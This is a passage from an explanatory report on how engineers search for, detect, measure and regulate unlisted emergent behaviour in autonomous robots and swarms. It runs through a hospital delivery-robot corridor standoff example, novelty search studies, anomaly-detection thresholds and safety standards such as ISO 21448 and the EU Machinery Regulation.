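The estimates also depend on recognising a new kind of behaviour as new. A program that labels the deliveries may file the first standoff under "gives way", which already has 300 entries. The number of kinds seen once, f₁, then stays at six, and the estimated missing mass stays at 0.006. If the program gave every standoff its own label according to the ward and the number of rounds, f₁ would rise with each one and the estimate would be too high. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and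 Simulation* (2026) shows how much the choice of what counts as a kind can matter. Between the 6th and 72nd hours of fuzzing, code coverage stayed largely flat while the measures of bugs kept changing, so a tester who counted pieces of code might have stopped too early.

Böhme accepts that his estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer can produce and errors the analysis can detect. He compares this to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh.

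The estimate is still useful as a warning. If the first 1,000 deliveries after the fleet grows contain 20 kinds of behaviour seen only once, the estimated missing mass has risen from 0.006 to 0.02, and something has probably changed. An autonomy framework could report the estimate next to its score, but the estimate is no longer valid once the fleet, the wards or the software changes.

### Very low failure rates

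Even one serious failure in 30,000 deliveries may be far too many. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, examined the limits on showing very low failure rates by testing. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that an autonomous vehicle is reliable.

Suppose a control system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the detection formula, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines running at once.

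To show that a car meets a limit of one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers in the United States, its makers would need 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 474 million miles. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers would take even longer. Schallau and colleagues consider it infeasible to drive the billions of failure-free miles that such arguments need for every new vehicle or software update.

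Researchers have therefore turned from driving miles to testing selected scenarios, many of them in simulation. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation of Highly Automated Vehicles* converts the required distance into a number of scenarios and compares it with the number testers could feasibly simulate. They could still simulate only about a tenth of the required scenarios. The paper proposes combining the approach with other ways of reducing the effort.

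Another reply is that engineers usually have some evidence before the test begins, such as a proof about a model, tests of the parts, or years of experience with an earlier version. *Bayesian* methods express this evidence as a probability (the *prior*) and update it with each run.

Suppose a model check has made the hospital's engineers 90% sure that a permanent standoff is impossible. They want to be 95% sure that its probability is no more than 1 in 10,000 per delivery. The result depends on what they assume about the other 10%. A cautious engineer assumes that, if the standoff is possible, its probability is only just above the limit, where it is hardest to detect. After n deliveries without a standoff, the remaining probability that it is too frequent is

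0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

This falls to 5% after about 7,500 deliveries, a quarter of the 30,000 that the engineers would need without the prior.

A less cautious engineer might assume that, if the standoff is possible, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption implies that a standoff, if possible, would probably be frequent, so a few deliveries without one are strong evidence that it is impossible. The engineer would reach 95% confidence after two deliveries, which is far too soon. The cautious calculation is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*, a family of methods that use the least favourable prior consistent with what the engineers are willing to claim.

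Experience with earlier software can shorten the test in a similar way. If the engineers count 20,000 clean deliveries by the old version in full, they need about 10,000 more. If they think the new version is different enough that each old delivery should count as a quarter of a new one, they need 25,000 more. The right weight depends on what the retraining changed, so it can't be calculated from a formula.

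The 90% also needs its own justification. For example, the model may have passed the check only because its robots act one at a time. If the 7,500 deliveries take place on wards with one robot each, the engineers will reach 95% confidence without testing the assumption most likely to be wrong.

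## Searching for behaviour nobody listed

Counts of rare behaviours can suggest that a hospital's list has gaps, but they don't show which behaviours are missing. Engineers can search for those in simulation before a robot goes on sale, and in recordings and sensor data once it is in use.

### Rewarding a robot for doing something different

Automatic searches for robot programs usually score each program by how well it does a task. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such scores can lead a search into a dead end. For example, someone whose fingers are stuck in a woven finger trap has to push them together before they will come out, and a search that rewarded only pulling them apart would reject that move. *Novelty search* ignores the task and rewards behaviour that differs from what earlier runs have shown. In Lehman and Stanley's maze and walking experiments,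 it did better than searching for the goal directly. It works as follows:

1. Create a group of random *controllers*, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into movements.
2. Run each controller in a simulator and describe what happened as a *behaviour vector*, a fixed list of numbers such as average speed.
3. Score each vector by its distance from the most similar ones in an archive of earlier runs.
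4. Add the new vectors to the archive. (Some versions add only those that are far from everything stored.)
5. Make new controllers by mixing and slightly changing the ones with the highest scores.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat until the time runs out.

If β₁ to βₖ are the k stored vectors nearest to a new vector b, and d is the distance between two vectors, the score is

Novelty(b) = [d(b, β₁) + d(b, β₂) + … + d(b, βₖ)] / k

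Suppose the hospital describes each ten-minute run by the percentage of battery used and the minutes spent moving. The archive holds three ordinary deliveries, (5, 8), (5, 9) and (6, 8), and k is 2. A robot that stays parked gets the vector (0, 0). Its nearest neighbours are √(5² + 8²) = 9.4 and √(6² + 8²) = 10 away, so its novelty is 9.7. A robot in a corridor standoff keeps driving back and forth, so its vector might well be (5, 9). That matches one delivery exactly and is 1 away from another, which gives a novelty of 0.5. The search would develop the parked robot further and drop the standoff.

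Adding the number of reversals as a third entry, with 0, 1 and 0 for the three deliveries and 30 for the standoff, raises the standoff's novelty to 29.5 and leaves the parked robot's at 9.7. The search can now find the standoff, but only because somebody thought of counting reversals.

### What the searches found in swarms

*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes what was apparently the first use of novelty search on robot swarms, to solve predefined tasks. In *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*, Brown, Turner and colleagues set no task and asked which behaviours a given kind of swarm can produce.

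Each simulated robot had two wheels and one sensor that detected only whether another robot was straight ahead, so four numbers were enough to define its controller. Thirty robots with the same controller moved in a walled square 50 robot-widths across. The behaviour vector had five entries: average speed, two measures of how the robots were spread around their common centre, and two measures of how much the group rotated.

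The search produced an archive of 8,020 runs. Brown and colleagues grouped similar runs by computer and watched a typical one from each group. They identified five emergent behaviours:

- cyclic pursuit, in which the robots form an evenly spaced, turning circle
- aggregation into a cluster
- dispersal
- wall following
- milling, in which they chase one another round without forming a perfect circle

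As far as Brown and colleagues knew, nobody had shown the last three behaviours in robots this simple. But the count of five behaviours depends partly on how they grouped the runs. Another grouping method missed milling and split cyclic pursuit into several versions that differed in speed and radius. Brown and colleagues accept that the boundaries between behaviours are subjective and may always be.

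In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) had people judge which swarm patterns looked alike, then used those judgements to train a neural network to give similar patterns similar vectors. Searching with these vectors and then grouping the runs worked better than picking the same number of controllers at random. A person still had to decide which of the resulting patterns were interesting and distinct.

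In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) then mixed two types of controller in one swarm of 24 robots. Across all their experiments they found 23 behaviours, 18 of them new for such simple robots. In one, a line of robots chases a robot of the other type around the arena. In another, robots of one type try to fence in the other type as it spreads out.

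The researchers also compared ways of choosing which runs a person watches. Grouping the whole archive by computer at the end gave at best 8.7 behaviours per search, while showing a person the three most novel runs after each of 50 generations gave 16.7. Even 150 runs chosen at random gave about 12, so the automatic grouping evidently missed rare behaviours that the search had already produced. However, the researchers were the only judges, and other people might have counted differently.

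### The vector decides what can be new

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of describing the same kind of swarm, this time with eight robots. The first column of figures below uses Brown and colleagues' five measures, and the second uses vectors learned from human judgements. The third uses vectors from a neural network trained on 6,000 simulated videos without human labels. The network received two altered copies of each video, such as one cropped and one rotated, and learned to give them similar vectors. Each search returned ten typical runs, and the table gives the average over three searches.

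| Behaviour returned | Hand-picked measures | Human judgements | Unlabelled video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Cyclic pursuit | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dispersal | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| No coherent pattern | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The robots could disperse in all three cases, but with two of the descriptions, no search found dispersal. In a separate test on 500 labelled videos, the hand-picked measures failed to distinguish dispersal from incoherent movement 27% of the time. An engineer who relied on those measures might have concluded that these robots don't disperse.

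A poor description can also make a search worse than chance. Mattson, Clark and Brown described behaviours with vectors from a network trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. In one set of novelty searches, 72% of the runs returned had no interesting pattern, compared with 27% when they filled the archive at random. The network probably assigned very different vectors to movements that a person would call equally aimless, so the search kept collecting them.

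*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviours the most challenging aspect of novelty search. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the diversity a search achieves depends on the beliefs of the person who chose the description. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) shows that exploration becomes biased when the measure of distance between behaviours doesn't fit the local structure of the behaviour space.

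This seems to be a milder form of the missing-category problem. The vector limits which differences the search can register, but unlike a list of behaviours, it doesn't require engineers to name each pattern in advance. An engineer who includes reversals in the vector doesn't need to have imagined a standoff, because the search may combine reversals with speed and position in ways nobody expected.

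### When a search runs dry

Novelty scores fall as the archive fills, whatever the robots do, so a search that has run for days without finding anything new may still have missed behaviours. Suppose the vector is a single number between 0 and 1 and the archive holds 1,001 evenly spaced values. Every further run must land within 0.0005 of a stored value, even if the robots do something remarkable that the number doesn't capture. *BR-NS* (2021) reports experiments in which two versions of novelty search eventually covered the whole of a small, bounded space of behaviours, but that completeness applies only to the chosen space.

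In larger spaces, a search can miss even behaviours that its own measures could distinguish. In the automatic searches by Mattson, Clark and Brown, a pattern in which some robots follow the walls while others stay in the middle appeared only when the archive was filled at random, never after a novelty search. For mixed swarms, there were 21⁸ × 5 (about 189 billion) possible settings, and each search tried 5,000 of them, or about one in 38 million. Novelty search is feasible because many settings produce the same behaviour, but it may never find a behaviour that needs an unusual combination of settings. *Novelty search*, a theoretical analysis, argues that the method behaves in the long run like a uniform random search. If so, a long search that finds nothing new is at best similar evidence to a large random sample.

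Searches in simulation are also limited by how closely the simulator matches the real robots. Mattson and colleagues adjusted their simulator to match eight real robots, for example by adding friction. They then tested 30 controllers that had produced a coherent pattern in the adjusted simulator, and 27 reproduced it on the real robots within three attempts. Only 5 of 18 controllers from the unadjusted simulator did so. Wall following and milling appeared only in the unadjusted simulator and never worked on the real robots, which could not slide along walls or past each other. Brown and colleagues had reported both among three new behaviours, also from a simulation without friction. They modelled a different robot, and whether it could perform these behaviours is unknown, but a list from simulation can evidently include behaviours that don't occur on real robots, as well as omit some that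 do.

The adjustments may also cause the search to miss behaviours. The real robots can drive at 20 cm/s, but at that speed they often failed to detect one another in time, so Mattson and colleagues limited them to 9 cm/s in the simulator. This was a sensible way to make the results carry over to the real robots, but it also excluded any behaviour caused by late detection.

All these searches vary the controller, because they are meant to find what a kind of robot could do under any program. The hospital has already bought its program and wants to know what that program does in different circumstances. Its engineers could keep the controller fixed and vary features of the situation, such as the number of robots, their starting times and the width of the corridor. The six steps stay the same, but the result depends on which factors they vary as well as on the vector.

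### Searching for broken rules

Other searches look for violations of a stated requirement. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the movements of other people. It earns a reward when the system breaks a requirement, but a smaller one if the disturbances were unlikely. Over many runs, it learns to produce fairly plausible sequences of disturbances that lead to failure.

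If the hospital requires every delivery within ten minutes, such a program could vary when two robots set off and find that deliveries are late when both enter a corridor almost together. It would find the standoff faster than random testing if near misses already caused small delays, because it could keep adjusting the departure times to make the delays longer. If a gap of two seconds causes no more delay than a gap of forty, the score doesn't indicate which adjustments bring the robots closer to a standoff, and the program has to find the right timing by luck.

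This kind of search is probably the better choice for known dangers, since every result is a violation that somebody cares about. But robots that gather by a warm air vent break no requirement, so finding that behaviour adds nothing to the search's score. Novelty search may find the gathering, along with many harmless oddities that a person then has to sort through.

Engineers can also probe robots that follow spoken or written instructions by changing the words or the scene. They need to try several wordings because success can depend on how people give the instruction, as it did in the π0.7 network's air-fryer test. In a hypothetical test, engineers ask a robot to fetch a cup, using ten wordings in each of eight kitchens and running each combination five times, for 400 runs. If the robot succeeds in 300 of them, its success rate is 75%.

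That figure measures a behaviour already on the list. To find others, the engineers have to watch the 100 failures. Some may involve the wrong cup, and in others the robot may start wiping the table. The engineers should also watch the successes, because the folding robot's unrequested vertical grip occurred while it was doing its job, and a count of successes and failures would have hidden it.

### Turning recordings into descriptions

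Harel and colleagues propose detectors of unspecified behaviour that would automate this watching. The detectors would extract short descriptions of what the robot did from sequences of events, video or other sensor data. An engineer could read these descriptions, and a computer could compare them with the specification.

For the corridor standoff, the raw material might be a log of one robot's movements:

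forward, back, forward, back, forward, back …

A program can easily shorten this to "forward and back, 14 times, with another robot within two metres". Comparing that summary with the specification is harder. Backing off for another robot is allowed, so a detector that checks each movement separately reports nothing. It has to treat the repetition itself as a pattern. But four possible movements give 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364 patterns of up to five steps, and the specification mentions hardly any of them. A detector that reported every unlisted pattern would be useless, so somebody still has to define what makes a pattern worth reporting.

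The video network of Mattson and colleagues does part of this job. It converts recordings into vectors without human labels, and a second program groups the vectors. People then name the groups, but no step compares them with a specification. A *vision-language model*, a neural network that can describe images in words, could draft the names. However, it might describe a standoff as "two robots giving way to each other", which is true at every moment but omits the problem that neither robot proceeds.

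A tool can also miss a behaviour because of how it samples a recording. Mattson and colleagues' network receives three still images from the second half of each one-minute run, which was enough to tell circles from clusters. But if two robots in a corridor repeated their movements at exactly the interval between the images, all three images would look the same and the robots would appear to be parked.

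Harel and colleagues see a related difficulty in explaining neural networks. A program can summarise what a network does as a large diagram of states and transitions, but few people could read it. They consider producing summaries that are both formal and easy to understand an open research problem. For now, people have an advantage in finding unexpected behaviour, because they often look for it without meaning to and are good at noticing near-accidents.

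### Alarms while the robot works

A *monitor* is software that checks a running robot against stated conditions. It might raise an alarm when a delivery takes more than ten minutes. Gyagenda and Roth's integrity monitor raises one when an error bound exceeds its limit. An *anomaly detector* learns from past data what normal operation looks like, instead of relying on stated conditions. It scores how unusual each new event is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

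A lower threshold misses fewer events but raises more false alarms. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 10,000 deliveries contain a standoff, and the detector scores each delivery by the number of times the robot reverses. Robots sometimes reverse during ordinary deliveries too, to get around beds and mop buckets.

| Alarm at | Standoffs caught | Standoffs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are standoffs |
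|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reversals | 10 | 0 | 400 | 2% |
| 6 reversals | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 12 reversals | 4 | 6 | 2 | 67% |

If a technician needs five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes 34 hours at the lowest threshold, four hours at the middle one and half an hour at the highest. Most hospitals would probably choose the middle threshold.

For a behaviour that nobody has listed, the engineers can count false alarms by reviewing the alarms, but they can't fill in the column of missed events because they don't know how many there were. They could stage some oddities and measure how many the detector catches, but that rate would cover only the oddities they had thought of. If standoffs, for example, were already common in the detector's training data, it may also classify them as normal.

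Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a problem but can't determine how to respond to it. If a car no longer slows down as quickly as it should, for example, an alarm doesn't show whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous roads or stop altogether. They want software that also identifies the causes of anomalies, if necessary by making the robot take extra actions to diagnose them. They add that neither monitors nor detectors of unfamiliar data are designed to detect when a robot's model of itself or its surroundings has become wrong. For example, a new cupboard might narrow a corridor that the robot's map still shows as wide enough for two, yet every sensor reading could look ordinary.

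### From an alarm to an entry on the list

An alarm usually records little more than a time, a place and a score. Suppose the hospital uses the threshold of six reversals, and at 3.12 one night a robot in the corridor outside ward 4 triggers an alarm with 28 reversals. The engineers have noticed something, but they can't yet name or measure it.

They start by comparing it with the other 47 alarms. Forty of the 48 came from robots steering around beds, buckets and a trolley. In the other eight, including the one at 3.12, a second robot was also reversing in the same corridor. This makes a faulty wheel sensor unlikely, since two robots would have to develop the fault at the same moment.

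Next, the engineers try to reproduce the event. Two robots sent into the corridor from opposite ends get stuck, while one robot alone passes easily, and so do two robots in a wider corridor. The combination of two robots and a narrow space therefore causes the problem. The engineers can now define a standoff. It begins when two robots in one corridor have each reversed three times without either getting through, and it ends when one of them gets through or a person intervenes. Requiring three reversals excludes robots that back off once and then pass, as they should.

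The definition lets the engineers measure the behaviour. The eight standoffs that triggered an alarm blocked corridors for 52 minutes in 10,000 deliveries. When the engineers apply the definition to the whole log, they also find the two that the detector missed, each of which cleared after two minutes. The total is 56 minutes, so the new entry on the list reads "Corridor standoff, 5.6 minutes of blocked corridor per 1,000 deliveries, twelve robots, current software."

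## What assurance methods and regulations require instead

The hospital's list now includes corridor standoffs, but its engineers still can't show that the list is complete. Regulators and standards bodies generally want developers to argue instead that a robot is safe enough, even though it may do something nobody has listed.

### Claims, evidence and reasoning

Engineers call such an argument an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* if it concerns safety. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, describes an assurance case as a claim about a property of a system, with the arguments and evidence that support it. The claim applies to a given use in a given operating domain, because a robot that is safe in a warehouse may not be safe on a children's ward.

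Suppose the hospital has adopted the rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first. Its engineers claim that standoffs will not delay an urgent medicine by more than ten minutes, and they have three pieces of evidence:

- In a model check, two robots always got through the corridor under the new rule.
- Twelve robots made 10,000 deliveries without a standoff.
- When two robots in a corridor have each reversed three times, an alarm calls a porter, who arrives within five minutes.

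The engineers also have to explain why this evidence supports the claim. The model check covers only two robots. After 10,000 deliveries without a standoff, they can say with 95% confidence that standoffs affect fewer than about 3 deliveries in 10,000. At 500 deliveries a day, there could still be one standoff a week, so the argument depends heavily on the porter. A reviewer might ask what happens if three robots block one another without reversing, which would not set off the alarm.

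The engineers could instead set the alarm to go off whenever an urgent medicine is five minutes late, whatever the cause, and ask the porter to carry it the rest of the way. The argument would then cover many behaviours nobody has listed, although it would not identify any of them.

Guidance on autonomous systems takes a similar approach to emergent behaviour. The University of York's *Controlling interactions at the system-level* warns that unsafe behaviour may emerge from interactions between parts that each meet their own requirements. Developers must provide "sufficient confidence" that they have identified and dealt with the potentially unsafe interactions. Assessors decide what is sufficient, and the University of York wrote its broader guidance on autonomous systems partly for them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers ready-made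 argument structures for systems that include machine learning. A template can prompt developers to discuss interactions, but developers still have to identify those interactions themselves.

### Writing requirements for a swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for assuring emergent behaviour in swarms. It adapts guidance on machine-learning components, partly because existing robot standards cover individual robots rather than the behaviour of a whole swarm. Its example is a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect, store and return jackets in small boxes.

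In the first stage, developers describe the robots, their surroundings and what the swarm should achieve. They also identify hazards, such as blocked paths through the cloakroom, and trace how a fault in one robot can affect its neighbours and then the whole swarm. Abeywickrama and colleagues draw this process as a simple chain, but note that the real sequence is complex and hard to separate into distinct causes.

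The second stage turns the hazards into requirements with numbers. The table gives some examples.

| Type | Requirement in the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 m/s when no robot is faulty, and fewer than two when some are |
| Adaptability | At any time, fewer than 10% of the robots have stood still for over ten seconds outside the delivery site |
| Adaptability | Every robot outside the delivery site moves at least every 100 seconds |
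| Human safety | Robots stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest |
| Environment | The swarm works as required on dry, smooth floors with steps no higher than 0.5 cm |

Most of these requirements limit something measurable without naming a behaviour. The 10% limit, for example, applies equally to a traffic jam, a deadlock and a crowd of broken robots, so it can expose a problem that nobody predicted. It would not expose the corridor standoff, because two robots that keep driving back and forth are never stationary and never collide, so they could meet both adaptability requirements throughout.

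Other requirements limit harm whatever the robots are doing. Each robot must weigh less than 3 kg and carry less than 2 kg, so near a guest its energy of motion stays below

½ × 5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.16 joules

This holds only if the robots know where the guests are. A separate requirement therefore restricts the swarm to places where people carry devices that reveal their location. An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but the one about these devices in simulation. The simulated room was an exact copy of their 4 m by 4 m laboratory, which is far smaller than a venue for 10,000 guests.

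### Testing the cloakroom swarm

The third stage sets out what data and tests the developers need. Abeywickrama and colleagues want the tests to be "complete", meaning that there are enough tests, of enough kinds and in enough environments, to be representative. They require developers to repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times" but don't specify the number. The developers also choose performance measures, such as the delivery rate, and record the assumptions behind their choices.

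In the fourth stage, the developers write rules for individual robots that should produce the right group behaviour. They may copy an idea from nature, design the rules by hand or evolve them by computer. They then test the swarm against the performance measures. A standoff could show up as a low delivery rate if the test environment includes a passage too narrow for two robots.

The fifth stage checks the swarm against each safety requirement, using a method that suits it. One requirement is that high-speed collisions must rise by less than 0.1% when half the robots have lost the motors on half their wheels. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend testing this in simulation or physical trials, because the movement of a robot with faulty wheels is difficult to model formally. For the 10% limit on stationary robots, they prefer probabilistic verification, which can calculate how long robots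 are likely to remain stationary.

The collision requirement is hard to test. If it forbids any high-speed collisions on any day, a healthy swarm's baseline is zero and a percentage increase has no meaning. If the limit applies to the average, a healthy swarm might have one such collision every ten days. An increase of 0.1% would then be one extra collision in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. No physical trial could detect that, and a simulation would have to cover a very large number of days.

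In the last stage, the developers install the software on real robots and test them in realistic conditions, with a way to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency. They also keep an "Erroneous Behaviour Log" of the differences they expect between the tests and everyday use. Behaviour outside the requirements is most likely to enter the process here. If the cloakroom staff saw two robots stuck in a doorway, the developers could log it, return to the second stage and write a requirement about getting through doorways. But no stage includes a dedicated search for behaviour the requirements don't mention, so the process depends on somebody noticing it.

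The evidence that AERoS works is still limited to the cloakroom. Abeywickrama and colleagues left a full worked example and other uses, such as a swarm that watches for fires, for later. Their 2024 trials with five physical robots tested some of the requirements more thoroughly, but also in a cloakroom.

### Unknown hazards on the road

The car industry standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explicitly allows for situations nobody has thought of. It covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still mistake a reflection on a wet road for a lane marking.

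Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The case of the two cars that repeatedly give way to each other on a slip road starts as unknown and hazardous. It becomes known once a test driver reports it, and it stops being hazardous if the engineers then fix the software and show that the cars merge safely. Developers must reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

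Nobody can count unknown scenarios, so developers have to estimate the risk they pose from road tests, simulations and searches. The standard has separate clauses on evaluating this residual risk, recommending release, and what to observe once the cars are in use. It also includes a process for resolving problems that appear after release. The standard sets no single figure for acceptable risk, so developers choose and justify their own criteria. A government authority may still decide for itself whether to allow the car on the road.

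### Approving and retesting autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is an internal policy that covers weapons but not unarmed robots. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commanders intend. If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask its operator for further input.

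The 2012 version of the directive was unusually direct in including the analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour in its testing guidelines, but this is a much weaker requirement than proving that none remains. Under the current directive's ethical principles, the department should be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour, which is useful even if no one has listed the behaviour.

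Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before use. Exceptions include some weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), senior officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It cites a department spokesperson, who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. That statement concerned the 2012 directive, but Human Rights Watch argues that the 2023 version kept some of the same loopholes.

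After a weapon is approved, officials must arrange monitoring to identify when a change in its design or surroundings calls for more tests. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change beyond what the original approval covered.

That list does not include the number of weapons working together. If a unit approved to fly one drone starts flying twelve of the same model, the algorithm and the targets may stay the same. Officials could reasonably treat the larger group as a new mission or a change in the drone's surroundings, but only if they recognised that the other eleven drones make a difference. An explicit rule about fleet size would remove the doubt.

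The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that the memorandum also calls for policy updates from the department. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the department's definitions of autonomous weapons, which can determine whether a weapon needs the senior review.

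### Machines that change after sale

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It would probably cover the hospital's robots. It includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means behaviour that can change through learning.

Before such a machine goes on sale, its manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but an independent body must take part in the assessment if a self-evolving system performs a safety function.

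The limit on task and space works well against some unforeseen behaviour. A hospital robot that learned to take a short cut through an operating theatre would break that limit, even if nobody had foreseen the route. But two robots that block a corridor because they have learned the same fixed wait stay within the limit, since they are still making deliveries where they are allowed to be. The manufacturer would have had to deal with this standoff only if it was foreseeable that the robots would learn the same wait.

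### Guidance from professional bodies

Under the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives, which are not legal duties, developers should define what "acceptably safe" means for their system and show that its specified behaviour remains safe under faults and foreseeable misuse. They should also check that behaviour in a wide range of situations and monitor the system in use well enough to identify new hazards.

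Monitoring detects when a robot leaves its operating domain and may need to stop or return at once. Developers can also use it to see whether robots keep leaving the domain, in which case they should reconsider their requirements, assumptions or operator training. A hospital whose robots regularly enter corridors narrower than the makers assumed would have good reason to repeat the tests, even if no robot had become stuck yet.

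The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives for autonomous systems mainly concern a single "platform", such as one vehicle, not a swarm. They do tell developers to consider other items that interact with it, including other copies of the same system. A developer following this advice might well test two robots together in a corridor. The club admitted in 2022 that the objectives had a stronger basis in theory than in practice and were not yet "proven through use". *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) updates the club's guidance.

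*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as radioactive sites, warns that testing "will struggle to be exhaustive" and recommends combining it with simulation and formal proof. It says developers should define every task fully, including what must be true before it starts, what should be true afterwards and how it might fail. They should also monitor the working robot and avoid letting it learn after deployment unless absolutely necessary. If the software or hardware changes, they should check that the whole system is still safe.

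The white paper also has a rule that people should come close to a robot only after developers have demonstrated that it can't harm them "under any circumstance", including failures. Like the energy limit on a slow hospital robot, this rule covers every behaviour without listing any. Developers can probably meet it for a light robot with a mechanical speed limit, but it may be impossible to meet for a robot strong enough to lift a patient.

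In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) want an independent body to check autonomous systems against regulations. They found that most existing standards say little about autonomy or uncertainty, and that engineers can't yet turn the written standards into specifications a computer can check. They therefore propose examining a system in three layers: its immediate reactions, the rules it follows, and the broader principles it uses when rules conflict. For a hospital robot, these might be stopping for an obstacle, giving way to beds, and delivering urgent medicine before clean linen.

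Fisher and colleagues also want certifiers to consider why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it has misread the limit needs a different repair from one that speeds to avoid a crash. Separating the layers could help engineers explain a standoff between two robots after seeing it, because each robot's decision to back off would be recorded. It would not necessarily help them predict a standoff, since both robots may have followed a sensible rule.

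| Rule or guidance | What developers must show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| AERoS | The swarm meets its stated requirements | The developers, with expert review |
| ISO 21448 | The remaining risk is acceptable, including risk from unknown scenarios | The developers, and in some cases a government authority |
| Directive 3000.09 | There is sufficient confidence that the weapon works as anticipated | Testers and senior defence officials |
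| EU Machinery Regulation | The machine is safe from foreseeable hazards | The manufacturer, and in some cases an independent body |
| Safety Critical Systems Club | The system is acceptably safe, and monitoring can identify new hazards | The developers, with a regulator where there is one |
| *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* | The robot meets its requirements and can't harm people close to it | The developers, with a regulator where there is one |

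### When it pays not to look

A duty to deal with foreseeable hazards may reward manufacturers for not looking for them. Suppose one company runs twelve robots together for 5,000 hours, finds that they can block a corridor, and has to fix the problem before it can sell them. A competitor that tests one robot at a time reports no such problem, so it spends less and its safety case lists fewer hazards.

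This may not work for the competitor, because "foreseeable" normally covers what a competent manufacturer should have expected, even if this one didn't think of it. A developer of Open-RMF has publicly warned that robots can block each other in doorways, so it would be hard to call a corridor standoff unforeseeable. The problem is more serious when nobody has published a description of the behaviour, because the careful company's own test records may then be the only evidence that anyone could have foreseen it.

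Regulators can reduce this advantage by also requiring manufacturers to search for emergent behaviours. They might require 3,000 test deliveries in the narrowest corridors of the customer's building, with as many robots as the customer plans to use. If the deliveries are independent, this gives a 95% chance of seeing any given behaviour that affects one delivery in 1,000. The manufacturer doesn't need to know in advance what the behaviour is, but somebody still has to recognise it when it happens. An assessor should choose the test conditions, because a manufacturer could otherwise fill the quota with easy deliveries.

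Such a search will still miss rare behaviours, so manufacturers also need to monitor their robots in use and report what they find. Reports are especially valuable because once a hospital has reported a new kind of standoff and the regulator has published it, no other manufacturer can reasonably claim that it was unforeseeable. Companies may keep quiet if every report leads to a fine, so it would be better to penalise them for hiding a behaviour than for reporting it.
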